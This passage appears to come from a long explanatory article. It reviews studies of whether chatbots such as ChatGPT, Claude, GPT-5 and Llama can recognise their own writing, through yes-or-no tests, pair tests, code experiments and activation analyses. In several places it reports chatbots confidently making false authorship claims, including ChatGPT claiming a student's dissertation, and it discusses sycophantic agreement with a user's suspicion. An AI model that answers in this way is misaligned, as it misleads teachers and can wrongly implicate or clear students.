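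It is also doubtful that ChatGPT and Bard were recognising their own writing. Humans wrote all the comparison texts, so a chatbot that could tell AI writing from human writing in general would have passed. The human texts were news reports, whereas the chatbots had written essays. The BBC passages averaged 348 words and contained several line breaks, while ChatGPT's essays averaged 194 words and had none. A chatbot could have scored well by noticing the genre or the layout.

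When Caiado and Hahsler asked Bard and Claude whether ChatGPT's essays were by a human or an AI, Bard identified only 4% as AI and Claude only 10%, so the essays were not obviously artificial to every chatbot. But this is a different question from whether a chatbot wrote a text itself, and Bard and Claude may have answered "human" by default.

Later studies support the doubts. Scores dropped close to chance in two studies, one by Bai and colleagues and one by Barkhordar and Thapa, when the comparison texts came from other models. Models seem to find it easier to tell their own writing from people's. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) found that Llama3-8b-Instruct, a small Meta model, could do this in three of four sets of texts (*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*).

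*Can AI Recognize Its Own Reflection?* (Burger, Talley and Trotter, 2025) followed up on Caiado and Hahsler with newer chatbots, but asked them only whether a text was by an AI or a human. GPT-4 Turbo correctly labelled all 25 of its own texts as AI. It also gave that label to 22 of 25 human-written texts, mostly textbook and classroom material of the sort a teacher might well paste in. It got its own texts right largely because it labelled most texts as AI, and its balanced accuracy across the 50 texts was 56%.

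Caiado and Hahsler also had each chatbot paraphrase its own essays. ChatGPT identified 90% of its original essays as its own, but only 40% of its paraphrases. Claude identified 4% of its originals and 80% of its paraphrases. Caiado and Hahsler had no firm explanation for this, and they tested only 50 texts per condition, but such large differences suggest that whether a chatbot identifies a text as its own can depend heavily on how the text was produced. ChatGPT may therefore give very different answers about a student's draft that it reworded and an essay that it wrote from scratch.

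### What makes a model say yes

If sensitivity is low, the answer depends mostly on policy. Several things could plausibly change the policy, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The wording of the question probably matters a lot, although none of these studies varied it systematically in a single-text test. The best clue comes from two studies that used the same version of DeepSeek-V3. The model almost never claimed a text when Bai and colleagues asked "Did you generate this text?", but it claimed between 24% and 39% of the solutions when Barkhordar and Thapa told it to consider its coding style. That instruction turns the question into one about resemblance, which is easier to claim than authorship. Caiado and Hahsler's prompt asked only about resemblance. However, the two DeepSeek-V3 results come from different kinds of text, essays and code, so comparing them can't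 show that the wording made the difference.

Bai and colleagues tried adding a list of the ten models that might have written the text to the prompt, but this changed the results little. Barkhordar and Thapa reworded their prompt only for the test in which a model picks its own solution out of a pair, and scores changed by up to ten points. They expect the yes-or-no policies to be sensitive to wording as well.

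A second possibility is *agreement with the user's suspicion*. Chatbots tend to go along with what a user seems to believe, which researchers call sycophancy. A teacher who writes "I think my student used you for this" may get more yeses than one who asks neutrally. *BASIL* (2025) describes a way to measure such effects. The researcher asks a model how probable something is without mentioning anyone's opinion, then after attributing an opinion to a third party, and then after stating it as the user's own. The size of the effect is the change in the log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the model's stated probability. A move from 50% to 73% is a change of about one unit.

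Applying this to essays of known origin would be easy. If a teacher's suspicion raised the rate of yes answers equally for the chatbot's own essays and for human ones, it would have made the chatbot readier to say yes without adding information about who wrote them. No such experiment on authorship seems to have been published, so the idea that ChatGPT told Mumm what he expected to hear remains a reasonable guess.

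*Training to disclaim knowledge* would push a model towards answering no. In May 2023 ChatGPT readily claimed to have written a dissertation from 2021, but in 2026 GPT-5 did not claim a single one of its own programs. In the study by Bai and colleagues, GPT-5 reasoned that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea" and leaned towards no. This is what one would expect if OpenAI had trained its models to avoid unsupported claims of authorship. Bai and colleagues conjecture that companies may deliberately suppress self-recognition so that models don't appear to be self-conscious. Testing either idea would require the same model before and after the relevant training, and usually only the company has both versions. Teachers who use ChatGPT might also get different answers from those in these experiments, because both teams reached GPT-5 through a service for developers, and ChatGPT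 adds its own standing instructions.

Finally, *a hedged reply can be taken as a confession*. Whether ChatGPT's qualified "Yes" about Mumm's dissertation counts as a claim depends on the scoring rule. Bai and colleagues treated any reply that contained the word "yes" as a yes. Barkhordar and Thapa accepted a reply only if its first line was the bare answer, and they excluded all others from the yes-rates. The dissertation reply would be a false claim under the first rule and no answer under the second. Mumm didn't state his rule in his email, and these studies did not test how teachers read such replies.

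### "I cannot know" as an answer

GPT-5 declined to answer yes or no on 5% to 10% of the items, depending on the collection, typically stating that it could not know whether it had generated the code. That is true if the question is whether the chatbot produced the text in some conversation, because the test took place in a new conversation, with no record to consult.

Barkhordar and Thapa left this reply out of the yes-rates, which seems right, but counted it as an error in raw accuracy. As a result, GPT-5's raw accuracy on two of the collections was 61%, below the 66.7% it would have scored by always saying no. Bai and colleagues' rule would normally record the reply as a no. A teacher might well also read it as a no and conclude that the chatbot had cleared the student.

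A flat no is the worse answer. GPT-5 answered no for at least 90% of the code it was shown, and those answers were false whenever it had written the code. Always denying authorship protects honest students from accusations like the one Mumm made, but it also wrongly clears anyone who did use the chatbot.

If the question is whether a copy of the same model wrote the text, "I cannot know" is a less satisfactory answer, because style is some evidence. A model like Claude Opus 4.1, told that half of the texts are its own, can guess correctly about six times in ten. An honest reply would include both the guess and how often such guesses are right.

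## Picking one's own text out of a pair

In a pair test, a researcher shows a model two texts, tells it that it wrote one of them, and asks which. Models usually score higher on pair tests than on the single-text test, and much of the early evidence that language models can recognise their own writing came from them. Some of those high scores have little to do with recognition, because a model can often find its own text by choosing the better or longer of the two.

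### What a second text adds

A pair test largely removes the effect of a model's general tendency to claim or deny texts, because even a model that gives the same answer about every text shown alone has to pick one of the two. It also lets the model compare the texts. An essay's using "not merely" twice means little by itself, but if the other essay never uses such phrases, the model only has to judge which of the two is closer to its own habits.

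Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, describe the choice with a simple formula, which also shows how much a second text should help. Suppose a language model gives every text a score for how much it seems like its own work. Other writers' texts get scores that vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and its own texts get scores that vary around X with the same spread. The model claims whichever text scores higher. With two texts, it is right with probability

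Φ(X/√2),

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. If X is 0, the model is guessing and is right half the time.

In a single-text test, such a model does best by saying yes whenever the score is above X/2, halfway between the two averages. Its balanced accuracy is then Φ(X/2). With X = 0.89, its accuracy would be about 73.5% on pairs and 67% on single texts, although its ability is the same in both. A badly placed cut-off, such as one so high that the model always says no, lowers its single-text accuracy further but doesn't affect its accuracy on pairs.

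A pair test has a drawback if the score a model gives each text also depends on the text's quality. If the other text gets a bonus of Q for being better, the chance of a right answer becomes Φ((X − Q)/√2). A model that writes better than its rival has a negative Q and can do well on the test even if X is 0. A model whose rival is much better has a Q larger than X and will be right less than 50% of the time. Claiming whichever text seems better is called the quality heuristic, and a tester who sees only an accuracy of 80% can't tell how much of it comes from this heuristic and how much from recognition.

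Models may also favour the first or the second text regardless of its content, so careful testers show every pair in both orders or randomise the order.

Telling a model that exactly one of two texts is its own gives it a large hint, which a teacher can rarely provide. If Mumm had shown ChatGPT two essays by students who had never used a chatbot and asked which one it had written, it would have had to wrongly claim one of the essays or reject the question.

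### GPT-4 and the news summaries

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Arjun Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles that already had human-written summaries. (Nina Panickssery co-wrote the Llama3 study mentioned earlier.) They adjusted the punctuation and opening capitals of the models' summaries to match the human ones, so that formatting would not give the answer away. Each model then saw one of its own summaries next to one by a person or another model, and had to say which it had written. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities that the model gave to the right answer.

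GPT-4 picked its own summary out of a pair with 73.5% accuracy, without any training for the task. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 did worse. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from GPT-3.5's or GPT-4's, and GPT-3.5 had trouble telling its own from GPT-4's. All three were most accurate when the other summary was written by a human.

The order of the summaries strongly affected the models' choices. Across this task and a similar one that asked which summary was better, swapping the two summaries changed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and Llama 2's 89%. Averaging over both orders cancels out a fixed preference for one position, but it also means that Llama 2's score depends on about one pair in nine, because in the rest it switched to the other summary after the swap.

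The weaker models had trouble picking out their own summaries when paired with stronger models' summaries, as they would if they were choosing the better summary. Human judges preferred GPT-4's summaries to Llama 2's 63% of the time and to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time. But GPT-4 found Llama 2's summaries no easier to rule out than GPT-3.5's. It should have done best against Llama 2 if it was simply choosing the better summary, so some of its 73.5% accuracy may have been real recognition.

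Of the three models, only GPT-4 did noticeably better than chance when the team showed one summary at a time. But on average it gave a 20% probability that it had written Llama 2's summaries, compared with 4% for its own and 1% for human ones.

### Human and machine continuations

The same year, Laine and colleagues included a self-recognition task in their Situational Awareness Dataset, a large set of questions about what models know of themselves and their circumstances. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reuses the task and describes how it works. The model receives the first 128 characters of a text and continues it. The tester puts this continuation next to the original human one and labels the writers Entity 1 and Entity 2. The model then has to say which entity it is or, in the other version, which entity wrote each text in a new pair.

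A model can match a new pair to the two entities without self-knowledge by comparing styles, as a person might match two letters to two samples of handwriting without knowing either writer. But the model must also know which style is its own to say which entity it is, so it could be good at the comparison and still get this last step wrong.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the results as mixed, with some models clearly above chance. However, the other text was always written by a human, so a model could pass by telling AI writing from human writing and knowing that it is an AI. The same is true of the high scores that Caiado and Hahsler reported in 2023. The difference may also have been easy to spot. In a pilot for *AwarenessBench*, all three human participants got every item right, so the team dropped the task from its human test and credited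 people with 100%.

### Security questions

Davidson and colleagues compared models only with each other. They asked each of ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3 70B, to write questions whose answers would help it tell another copy of itself from a different model. The questions were meant to work like the security questions a bank uses to check a customer's identity.

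All ten models then answered a sample of the questions in new conversations, with prompts that didn't say what the questions were for. The team discarded answers that named a model or company. It then showed each model a question with two, three or five of the answers, always including the model's own, and asked it to pick the one it had most likely written. Each model made more than 45,000 of these choices.

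The questions ranged from poems to counting the letter "e" in a sentence. Many invited arbitrary choices, which is sensible, since a model that knew its own habits could predict what it would choose. But different models sometimes made very similar choices. One of GPT-3.5's questions called for a vivid childhood memory, and its own answer was about running through sprinklers with its siblings on hot summer days. Llama 3 70B responded that it was an AI with no childhood, but offered a made-up memory, also about running through sprinklers with siblings in summer.

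No model recognised its own answers consistently. Some scored well over 50%, and others well under. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only 30% of the time. The models roughly agreed about whose answers to claim, and apart from GPT-4, the order of the models whose answers were claimed most often resembled public rankings of model ability. When Davidson and colleagues asked which answer the models *preferred*, without mentioning authorship, the overall results were much the same. They concluded that models try to pick the best answer, whoever wrote it.

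Adding the two scores for a pair of models gives a rough check on this. If both models always claimed the same answer because they agreed it was better, one would be right exactly when the other was wrong, and their scores would add up to 100%. If both recognised their own work perfectly, the sum would be 200%. The scores for Opus and GPT-3.5 add up to 118%, so they mostly agreed. The extra 18 points could come from recognition, or from each model preferring its own kind of answer.

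Models reached 90% on some questions, usually because something in the answer gave away its author. Llama 3 70B often opened with a compliment or some enthusiasm about the request. Claude 3 Opus often began by declining on the grounds that it was an AI, then answered anyway. With answers of at most 100 words, Opus picked its own 82% of the time when that answer had an opening of this general kind, and 62% of the time when it had neither such an opening nor a refusal. The models did no better on questions they had written than on questions from other models, so they seem to have been unable to predict what would give them away.

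Davidson and colleagues suggest that post-training may be the cause. A model trained to give replies that people rate highly might treat any excellent reply as something it would write, and companies whose raters have similar tastes would end up with models that agree on which replies are excellent. They did not test this conjecture.

### How closely recognition follows quality

GPT-4's success with summaries and the failure of the security questions seem to contradict each other. St. Amand and colleagues thought the difference might lie in the tests, so they ran many versions of the test on one set of up to 21 models. The versions covered both pairs and single texts, and four kinds of writing: summaries of how-to articles, replies to ordinary chatbot requests, replies to sensitive requests (one user wants to fake a bank statement) and computer code. They also repeated the test with a nearly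 identical prompt that asked which text was better instead of which was the model's own.

When shown pairs of texts, models that more often identified their own text correctly also tended to rate it as the better one. The R², which is the share of variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for, was between 0.61 and 0.89, depending on the kind of writing. At 0.89, a model's recognition score can be predicted closely from its quality judgments. For single texts, the R² ranged from 0.04 to 0.75, partly because single-text scores bunch together near 50% and leave less variation to explain.

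A model might claim a text because it is good, or rate a text highly because it recognises its own work, and a correlation can't show which. Models picked their own text close to 100% of the time against much weaker writers, but less than 50% of the time against stronger ones. This suggests the first explanation, because a model that recognised its own text would have no reason to choose the other one just for being better.

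St. Amand and colleagues measured models' strength by Elo rating, which is calculated from people's votes between pairs of chatbot replies. A model 100 points ahead should win about 64% of the votes. In pair tests with quoted texts, a model's accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for each 100 points in its favour, and average accuracy against an equally rated rival was 60%. By these figures, the average model would fall to 50%, or chance, against a rival about 66 points ahead. People would prefer that rival's replies only about 59% of the time, so even a fairly small difference in quality can stop a model from picking out its own work better than chance.

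The 60% at equal ratings is the study's best evidence that quality isn't the only factor. Of 23 model configurations, 21 scored above 50%, 17 of them reliably. Alibaba's Qwen3 80B reached 78%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 75% and Claude Opus 4.1 72%. The same Qwen and Gemini configurations each scored 51% on single texts. GPT-4.1 did better on single texts (60%) than on pairs (53%), so a model's rank on one test is a poor predictor of its rank on the other.

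This remainder may not all be recognition. Two models with equal overall ratings can differ in how well they summarise or write code. St. Amand and colleagues did not control for text length or for whether the answers were correct. When they used only rivals within 20 rating points of each other, some models stayed above chance, but few pairs were left, and many of those came from the same company.

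The results of both early studies could therefore be correct for their own tests. GPT-4 was the strongest writer of the three models in the summary experiment, so the quality heuristic helped it. In a pool of ten models, the same heuristic makes stronger models look good at recognition and weaker ones look worse than chance.

### Texts placed in the model's own turns

In most of these tests, the texts appear in the user's message, as they would if a teacher pasted in an essay. Putting a text in the model's own turn changes the task, because the software labels each message with its source and the model may rely on that label.

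In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the label from that of style by placing identical text in the model's turn, the user's turn or the developer's instructions. When asked who had written the text, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" (meaning the model itself) with a probability of 0.77 if the text was in its own turn and at most 0.07 if it was elsewhere. Only seven of the 25 models tested recognised their own messages in this way.

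St. Amand and colleagues put both texts in the model's turns, so that the label could not give the answer away, and told the model that one was a replacement. With a single text, as the previous section described, no model was more than five points from chance at equal ratings. With two, the average was 60% and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 79%. Opus apparently needed a second reply for comparison to tell that one was not its own.

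A long text can provide that comparison by itself. Zhu, Bassman and colleagues, in *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, had one model write a story and another change part of it, then asked the first to find the changed part. Across 36,000 stories, six leading models consistently beat random guessing, though their success depended heavily on which two models were paired. They did worse on longer stories, and changes near the beginning or end were the hardest to find. Of these tests, this one is closest to looking for a few chatbot sentences in a student's essay. But a model can find the changed part by noticing a break in style, without knowing which style is its own.

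### Longer programs and missing comments

Quality is hard to measure in an essay, but some features that make code look better can be counted. Barkhordar and Thapa ran pair tests on solutions to 257 short Python problems, using the five models from their yes-or-no test. They also scored simple rules, such as "choose the longer solution", on the same pairs.

When shown its own code alongside Grok 4 Fast's, GPT-5 picked its own 81.9% of the time. Two simple rules did better on the same pairs. Choosing the solution with more characters was right 97.5% of the time, and choosing the one with a docstring, a short description that programmers put at the start of a function, was right 91.8% of the time. GPT-5's score therefore isn't good evidence that it recognised its own code.

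The table shows all seven pairings, and the last column averages the two models' scores. As with the security questions, two models that always agreed on which solution to claim would average 50%.

| Model A and model B | A's code longer | A picks its own | B picks its own | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast | 97% | 81.9% | 41.1% | 62% |
| GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 78.8% | 30.5% | 55% |
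| Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 81.2% | 29.3% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 83.9% | 31.0% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 64.1% | 39.5% | 52% |
| GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 47.9% | 31.5% | 40% |
| GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 45.1% | 50.0% | 48% |

Claude Haiku seems excellent at recognising its own code when the rival is DeepSeek and terrible when the rival is GPT-5, though its ability presumably didn't change between the two tests. DeepSeek wrote much shorter solutions than GPT-5, Claude Haiku or Gemini, and it mostly picked their solutions as its own. Across all 14 scores in the table, accuracy had a correlation of 0.93 with how often the model's own solution was the longer one. The overall average is about 53%, so the models show very little self-recognition when both sides of each pairing are counted.

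GPT-5 seems to have relied on documentation as well as length, though documented solutions are usually longer. It did no better than chance at picking out its own solution when the other was by Claude Haiku or Gemini, whose solutions have descriptions like its own. When only one of the two solutions by GPT-5 and Grok had a docstring, GPT-5 claimed that one 85% of the time.

Barkhordar and Thapa then removed most of these cues. A program deleted the docstrings, comments and type hints (notes about what kind of data a function expects). It also renamed the variables inside each function to v_0, v_1 and so on, and formatted all the code the same way. Every solution still passed or failed the same tests as before.

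GPT-5's score against Grok fell from 81.9% to 45.2%, which is no better than guessing. DeepSeek's score against GPT-5 rose from 30.5% to 56.5%, also close to guessing, because the clean-up had removed the cues that were misleading it. Claude Haiku stayed well below chance against GPT-5, at 35.3%. The clean-up had left a difference in length, and Haiku tended to pick the longer solution, which was now usually GPT-5's.

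After the clean-up, a character-based classifier like the one described earlier could still tell GPT-5's code from Grok's 93.9% of the time. The code therefore still contained evidence of authorship, but asking GPT-5 which solution it had written did not reveal it. The classifier had an advantage because Barkhordar and Thapa had trained it on labelled examples, whereas GPT-5 had to rely on whatever it already knew about its own code. Code with variables called v_0 may also not look like any model's work. And with a little over 200 pairs per comparison, the test could have missed a small remaining ability in GPT-5 to recognise its own code.

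### Telling two writers apart and naming them wrongly

A model that can't tell its own text from another's should score about 50% on a pair test, just as someone who guesses 200 coin tosses will get about 100 right. Someone who gets only 16 right must know something about the coin. Likewise, a model that scores far below 50% can tell the two kinds of text apart but is wrong about which is its own.

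DeepSeek, for example, scored low because it separated its own short solutions from the longer ones but then claimed the longer ones as its own. Reversing all of its answers in the three pairings would have given about 70% accuracy. Averaging one model's 30% with another's 80% and reporting that models are "near chance" would hide the fact that both can tell their own text from the other.

Barkhordar and Thapa found stronger cases when they asked models about other models' code. The judge saw two solutions and the names of the two models that wrote them, and had to say which solution a particular model had written. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex judged solutions by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and was right 7.8% of the time when asked for Opus's solution and 31.1% of the time when asked for Gemini's.

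Asking about both authors helps to distinguish a judge that can't tell the solutions apart from one that can but mixes up the names. A judge that can tell them apart will pick one solution for Opus and the other for Gemini, which a guessing judge will do only half the time. GPT-5.3-Codex picked different solutions for the two on 75% of the problems, getting both names right on 7% of all problems and swapping them on 68%.

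The likely reason is that GPT-5.3-Codex wrongly associated docstrings with all Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5 put docstrings in 98% of its solutions, which could explain the association, but Opus 4.6 used one in only 7 of its 257 solutions. Always choosing the solution without a docstring would have identified Opus's code 98% of the time, yet GPT-5.3-Codex usually chose the one with a docstring. Barkhordar and Thapa point out that the judge may instead have rated Opus as the stronger model and attributed the more polished code to it. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

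The plain quality heuristic produces a different pattern. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged Claude Haiku against DeepSeek, it correctly identified Haiku's code 77% of the time but DeepSeek's only 27% of the time. On 90% of the problems it picked the same solution whichever model it was asked about, usually the longer one, so the Haiku result alone would have overstated its ability to recognise Claude's code.

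A prompt can also give away the answer. In an early version of this experiment, the prompt listed the two authors in the same order as their solutions. Most judges scored between 86% and 99%, and they could have done so without reading any code. Barkhordar and Thapa noticed the problem and put the names in random order.

In one case, a model did seem to use some knowledge of style. GPT-5.3-Codex identified Gemini 2.5 Flash's code 76% of the time when the alternative was GPT-5's, while the best simple rule was right only 53% of the time. GPT-5.3-Codex is closely related to GPT-5 and may have recognised the family style. Its score dropped to 58% after the clean-up, so it had relied mostly on the comments, type hints and names.

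Newer models are much better at identifying which company's model wrote a text, at least for some companies. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues collected short stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. They showed leading models one text at a time and asked who had written it, without giving a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon both named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In the 2025 study by Bai and colleagues, models asked to pick the author from a list of ten did no better than guessing.

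The two studies differed in more than the models they used. Desai and colleagues asked for the company as well as the exact model, and the 98% is the accuracy for the company. They also prompted the judge to list the features it noticed, with quotations, and weigh them before answering. On texts from the other eight companies, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were right at most 35% of the time. The judges usually mistook texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude's, perhaps because some developers train their models on the output of stronger ones.

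The 98% means that the strongest models of late 2026 can detect much of the evidence in a text that earlier models missed, even without a second text for comparison. They were asked who made the text, not whether they had written it themselves. A Claude model that correctly answers "Anthropic" has ruled out ChatGPT and Gemini, but to say that a copy of itself wrote the text, it would still have to tell its own essays from those of every other Claude model.

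## What inside a model lies behind a claim of authorship

A model can carry information about who wrote a text and still answer badly when asked. Researchers look for that information by recording the numbers a model computes while it reads, before it answers. They need a copy of the model that they can run and alter themselves, so most of this work uses openly released models such as Meta's Llama, which are much weaker than the best chatbots of late 2026.

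### A direction that makes Llama claim a text

Llama-3-8B-Instruct turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers and passes the list through 32 layers, each of which updates the numbers by adding to them. These numbers are the model's *activations* and, unlike its weights, they depend on the text it has processed so far. Anything the model has computed about an essay by the time it answers must be in its activations.

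In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery first tested the model's behaviour. They used four sets of at least 1,000 texts each: two of news summaries, one of answers based on Wikipedia articles and one of document continuations. They showed the model one text at a time, asked whether it had written it, and recorded the probability that it would answer "Yes". A trial counted as correct if this probability was higher for the model's own text than for a human-written one, so a general tendency to answer "Yes" did not affect the score. The model scored 57%, 61%, 52% and 66% on the four sets, and only the 52% could easily be due to chance.

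The base model, Llama-3-8B before post-training, scored between 48% and 51%. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the chat model learned its own style during post-training. The comparison is a little unfair to the base model, because it hasn't learned to answer questions either. Even so, length influenced its choices between pairs of news summaries. Its own summaries were longer than the other writers', but it treated the longer text as someone else's. The chat model linked length to authorship correctly.

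Length explained much of the chat model's success on pairs. At first it could tell its own texts from human ones in all four sets, and from other models' texts in most of them. Ackerman and Panickssery then trimmed every text to the same number of characters. The model could still tell its own texts from human ones, though mostly less often, but it largely lost the ability to tell them from other chatbots' texts. They suggest that length may be a legitimate cue, since long replies are part of the model's style. That seems fair, but length is a crude cue that would fit any wordy chatbot.

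They then examined the model's activations on 290 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a person, where the model had judged both correctly. For each layer, they averaged the activations just before the answer and subtracted the average for human texts from the average for the model's own. The result is a *direction*, a list of numbers that describes how the activations differ between "I wrote this" and "someone else did". They removed the part that related only to printing particular words, such as "Yes" or "A".

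*Steering* means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. At layers 14 to 16, with the right strength, steering made the model claim to have written every text it saw, including those written by humans. Subtracting the direction made it deny having written any of them, including its own. When asked who had written a news report about election lawsuits, the normal model guessed a journalist, while the steered model answered, "I think that I wrote this!" The direction doesn't simply make the model agree, because adding it at layer 16 had no effect on the answers to an unrelated yes-or-no question. Subtracting it, however, made the model somewhat more negative in general.

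The direction affects how readily the model claims texts much more than how well it distinguishes its own texts from others. When Ackerman and Panickssery deleted the direction from the activations, the share of texts the model claimed fell from about half to under 30%, regardless of who had written them. The model's own texts activate the direction slightly more than human texts. But among its own document continuations, the correlation between how strongly a text activated the direction and how likely the model was to claim it was only 0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in that likelihood.

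The texts that activated the direction most were cheerful and conversational, and those that activated it least were unpleasant or highly technical. Post-training rewards cheerful, conversational replies, so the model may be responding to whether a text sounds like a chat assistant. That would explain why it was bad at telling its own writing from other chatbots' when the texts were the same length. It is hard to say how strongly the essays by Mumm's students would have activated the direction.

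### Information that never reaches the answer

Zhou and colleagues found much better information about a text's source in the activations of their three small models than in the models' yes-or-no answers. They recorded the final layer's activations just before each answer and, for each source, found the few directions that captured most of the activations from its texts. They then assigned each new text to the source whose directions fitted its activations better, and altered the model's activations so that it printed the corresponding answer.

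With this procedure, accuracy rose from 39% to 83% for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, from 49% to 66% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 49% to 88% for a small DeepSeek model. Zhou and colleagues describe this as awakening an awareness that the models already had. But the researchers calculate the answer themselves, using texts whose authors they know, and the model only prints it. The experiment shows that the information exists inside the model, but not that the model can use it to answer a question.

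They attribute the gap to the last step, in which a model converts thousands of numbers into probabilities for words and inevitably loses information. But a correct yes or no needs only one bit, and the final layer evidently contained enough information for that. A simpler explanation is that nothing in these models' training connected this difference between texts with the word "yes".

The separation is clearest when the other writer is human. Qwen's activations distinguished its own texts from human ones 99.5% of the time, but from Llama's only 66%. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) got similarly high scores with one- or two-sentence summaries of BBC articles. They averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activations over each summary and trained a simple classifier to tell Llama's summaries from human ones. Given one of each, the classifier would rank Llama's higher about 99%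 of the time. The same model scored 49% when Zhou and colleagues simply asked it. Since the only comparison texts here were human, the classifier may have learned to recognise AI summaries in general rather than Llama's in particular.

### Predictable text and the entropy gap

A model might recognise its own text because the text is easy for it to predict. The usual measure of predictability is *perplexity*, which is low when the model gave high probabilities to the tokens that came next. A model tends to generate tokens to which it gives high probabilities, so its own writing should have low perplexity.

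This works well only if the model is also given the prompt that produced the text, which a teacher checking a student's work almost never has. In the BBC experiment, perplexity separated Llama's summaries from human ones 99% of the time with the prompt included, but only 48% of the time without it, which is no better than guessing.

Even when perplexity would help, the model's answers may not reflect it. In Ackerman and Panickssery's document continuations, where Llama was shown the opening of each document, its own text had the lower perplexity in 99% of pairs. But perplexity had little connection with which text Llama claimed as its own. No correlation in any of their comparisons exceeded 0.16, and some had the opposite sign to the one expected.

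A larger Llama is much better at claiming its own text, and predictability does seem to matter for this model, though in a more complicated way. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) showed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct about 30 one-sentence news summaries it had written and about 30 written by humans, and recorded the probability that it answered "Me" rather than "Someone else". This probability averaged between 0.85 and 0.88 for its own summaries and close to zero for human ones. In another test, with 20 summaries of each kind, the averages were 0.85 and 0.16, and 90% of the answers were right.

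These scores are far higher than those Bai and colleagues reported for more capable models, probably mainly because the comparison texts were different. Bai and colleagues asked models to tell their own essays from those of nine other chatbots, whereas the clearest separation here is from human writing. The 70B model was also nearly as confident that it had written its base model's summaries, though the base model has different weights, as it was about its own. If it can't reject the base model's summaries, its high score on human texts is weak evidence of how well it could tell its own writing from another chatbot's.

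The kind of text and the model also matter. News summaries follow conventions, and newspaper writers often use clipped phrases in them that chatbots avoid. Llama-3-8B scored only 57% on summaries of articles from the same collection, so the larger model may be better at this. Asvin G. also recorded probabilities, which can reveal a preference that doesn't show in a model's printed answers.

To find out what the model was responding to, Asvin G. had it summarise 30 articles as each of 22 characters, using standing instructions such as "You are a pirate". The model then judged the summaries with no character assigned. It gave a librarian's summaries a 0.89 probability of being its own and a pirate's 0.05, although the same model had written both.

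The entropy of a prediction is

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over every token that could come next and p is the token's probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A certain prediction has an entropy of 0, and a fair coin toss has 0.69. For each character, Asvin G. calculated an *entropy gap*:

gap = H(assistant reading the character's text) − H(character reading its own text).

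Both terms are averages over the tokens of the summaries. If the average entropy on the pirate's summaries were 1.5 nats for the ordinary assistant's predictions and 0.9 nats for those of the model playing the pirate, the gap would be 0.6 nats. A gap near zero means that the assistant's predictions are, on average, about as uncertain as the character's.

The larger the gap, the less likely the model was to claim the text. Across the 22 characters the correlation was −0.81, so the gap accounts for about two thirds of the differences between them. This correlation uses averages for each character, and it could be weaker for individual summaries.

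Memorised text shows that the model doesn't claim everything it can easily predict. Llama saw famous passages of Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence so often in training that it predicts them with very low entropy, but it gives almost no probability to having written them. The entropy gap wouldn't explain this either, since a memorised passage should be easy to predict whatever character the model is playing. The model probably recognises these passages as other people's. It is good at naming famous authors from a few snippets, and Asvin G. found signs that it does this partly in the same layers, and at the same positions in the text, as when it recognises its own writing. It may therefore represent itself as one more author it can recognise.

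Steering the activations along a direction related to entropy also made the model claim nearly every summary or deny nearly every one, depending on which way they were pushed. Most of the effect came from the tokens before the summary. When Asvin G. altered only the activations for the summary itself, the model never switched to claiming a human-written summary. A claim of authorship can therefore change greatly without any change in how the model reads the text.

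### Noticing that one is writing now

A model partway through a reply has more evidence about whether it wrote the text than a model reading a pasted essay, because it can still use the results of computing what it was about to write.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models are unusually certain when they write as the assistant. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median entropy was 0.02 nats in its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text, which is about the uncertainty of a choice among five or six equally likely tokens.

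To test whether chat replies are simply easier to predict than web pages, G. and Lindsey had five models answer the same 20 prompts and then gave each model all the answers to read. Each model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. For Llama, the difference was largest when the text was in the assistant's turn, but it remained when the text was in the user's turn, as a pasted essay would be. The difference was essentially absent in models with about two billion weights and was between 0.1 and 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion.

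Post-training seems to create the internal difference between a model's own text and others'. The developers of OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion weights, released copies from several stages of training. The base model showed no such difference. After training on sample conversations, the model showed one only in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences between replies then extended the difference to text outside that turn, and a last stage that rewarded correct answers widened it further.

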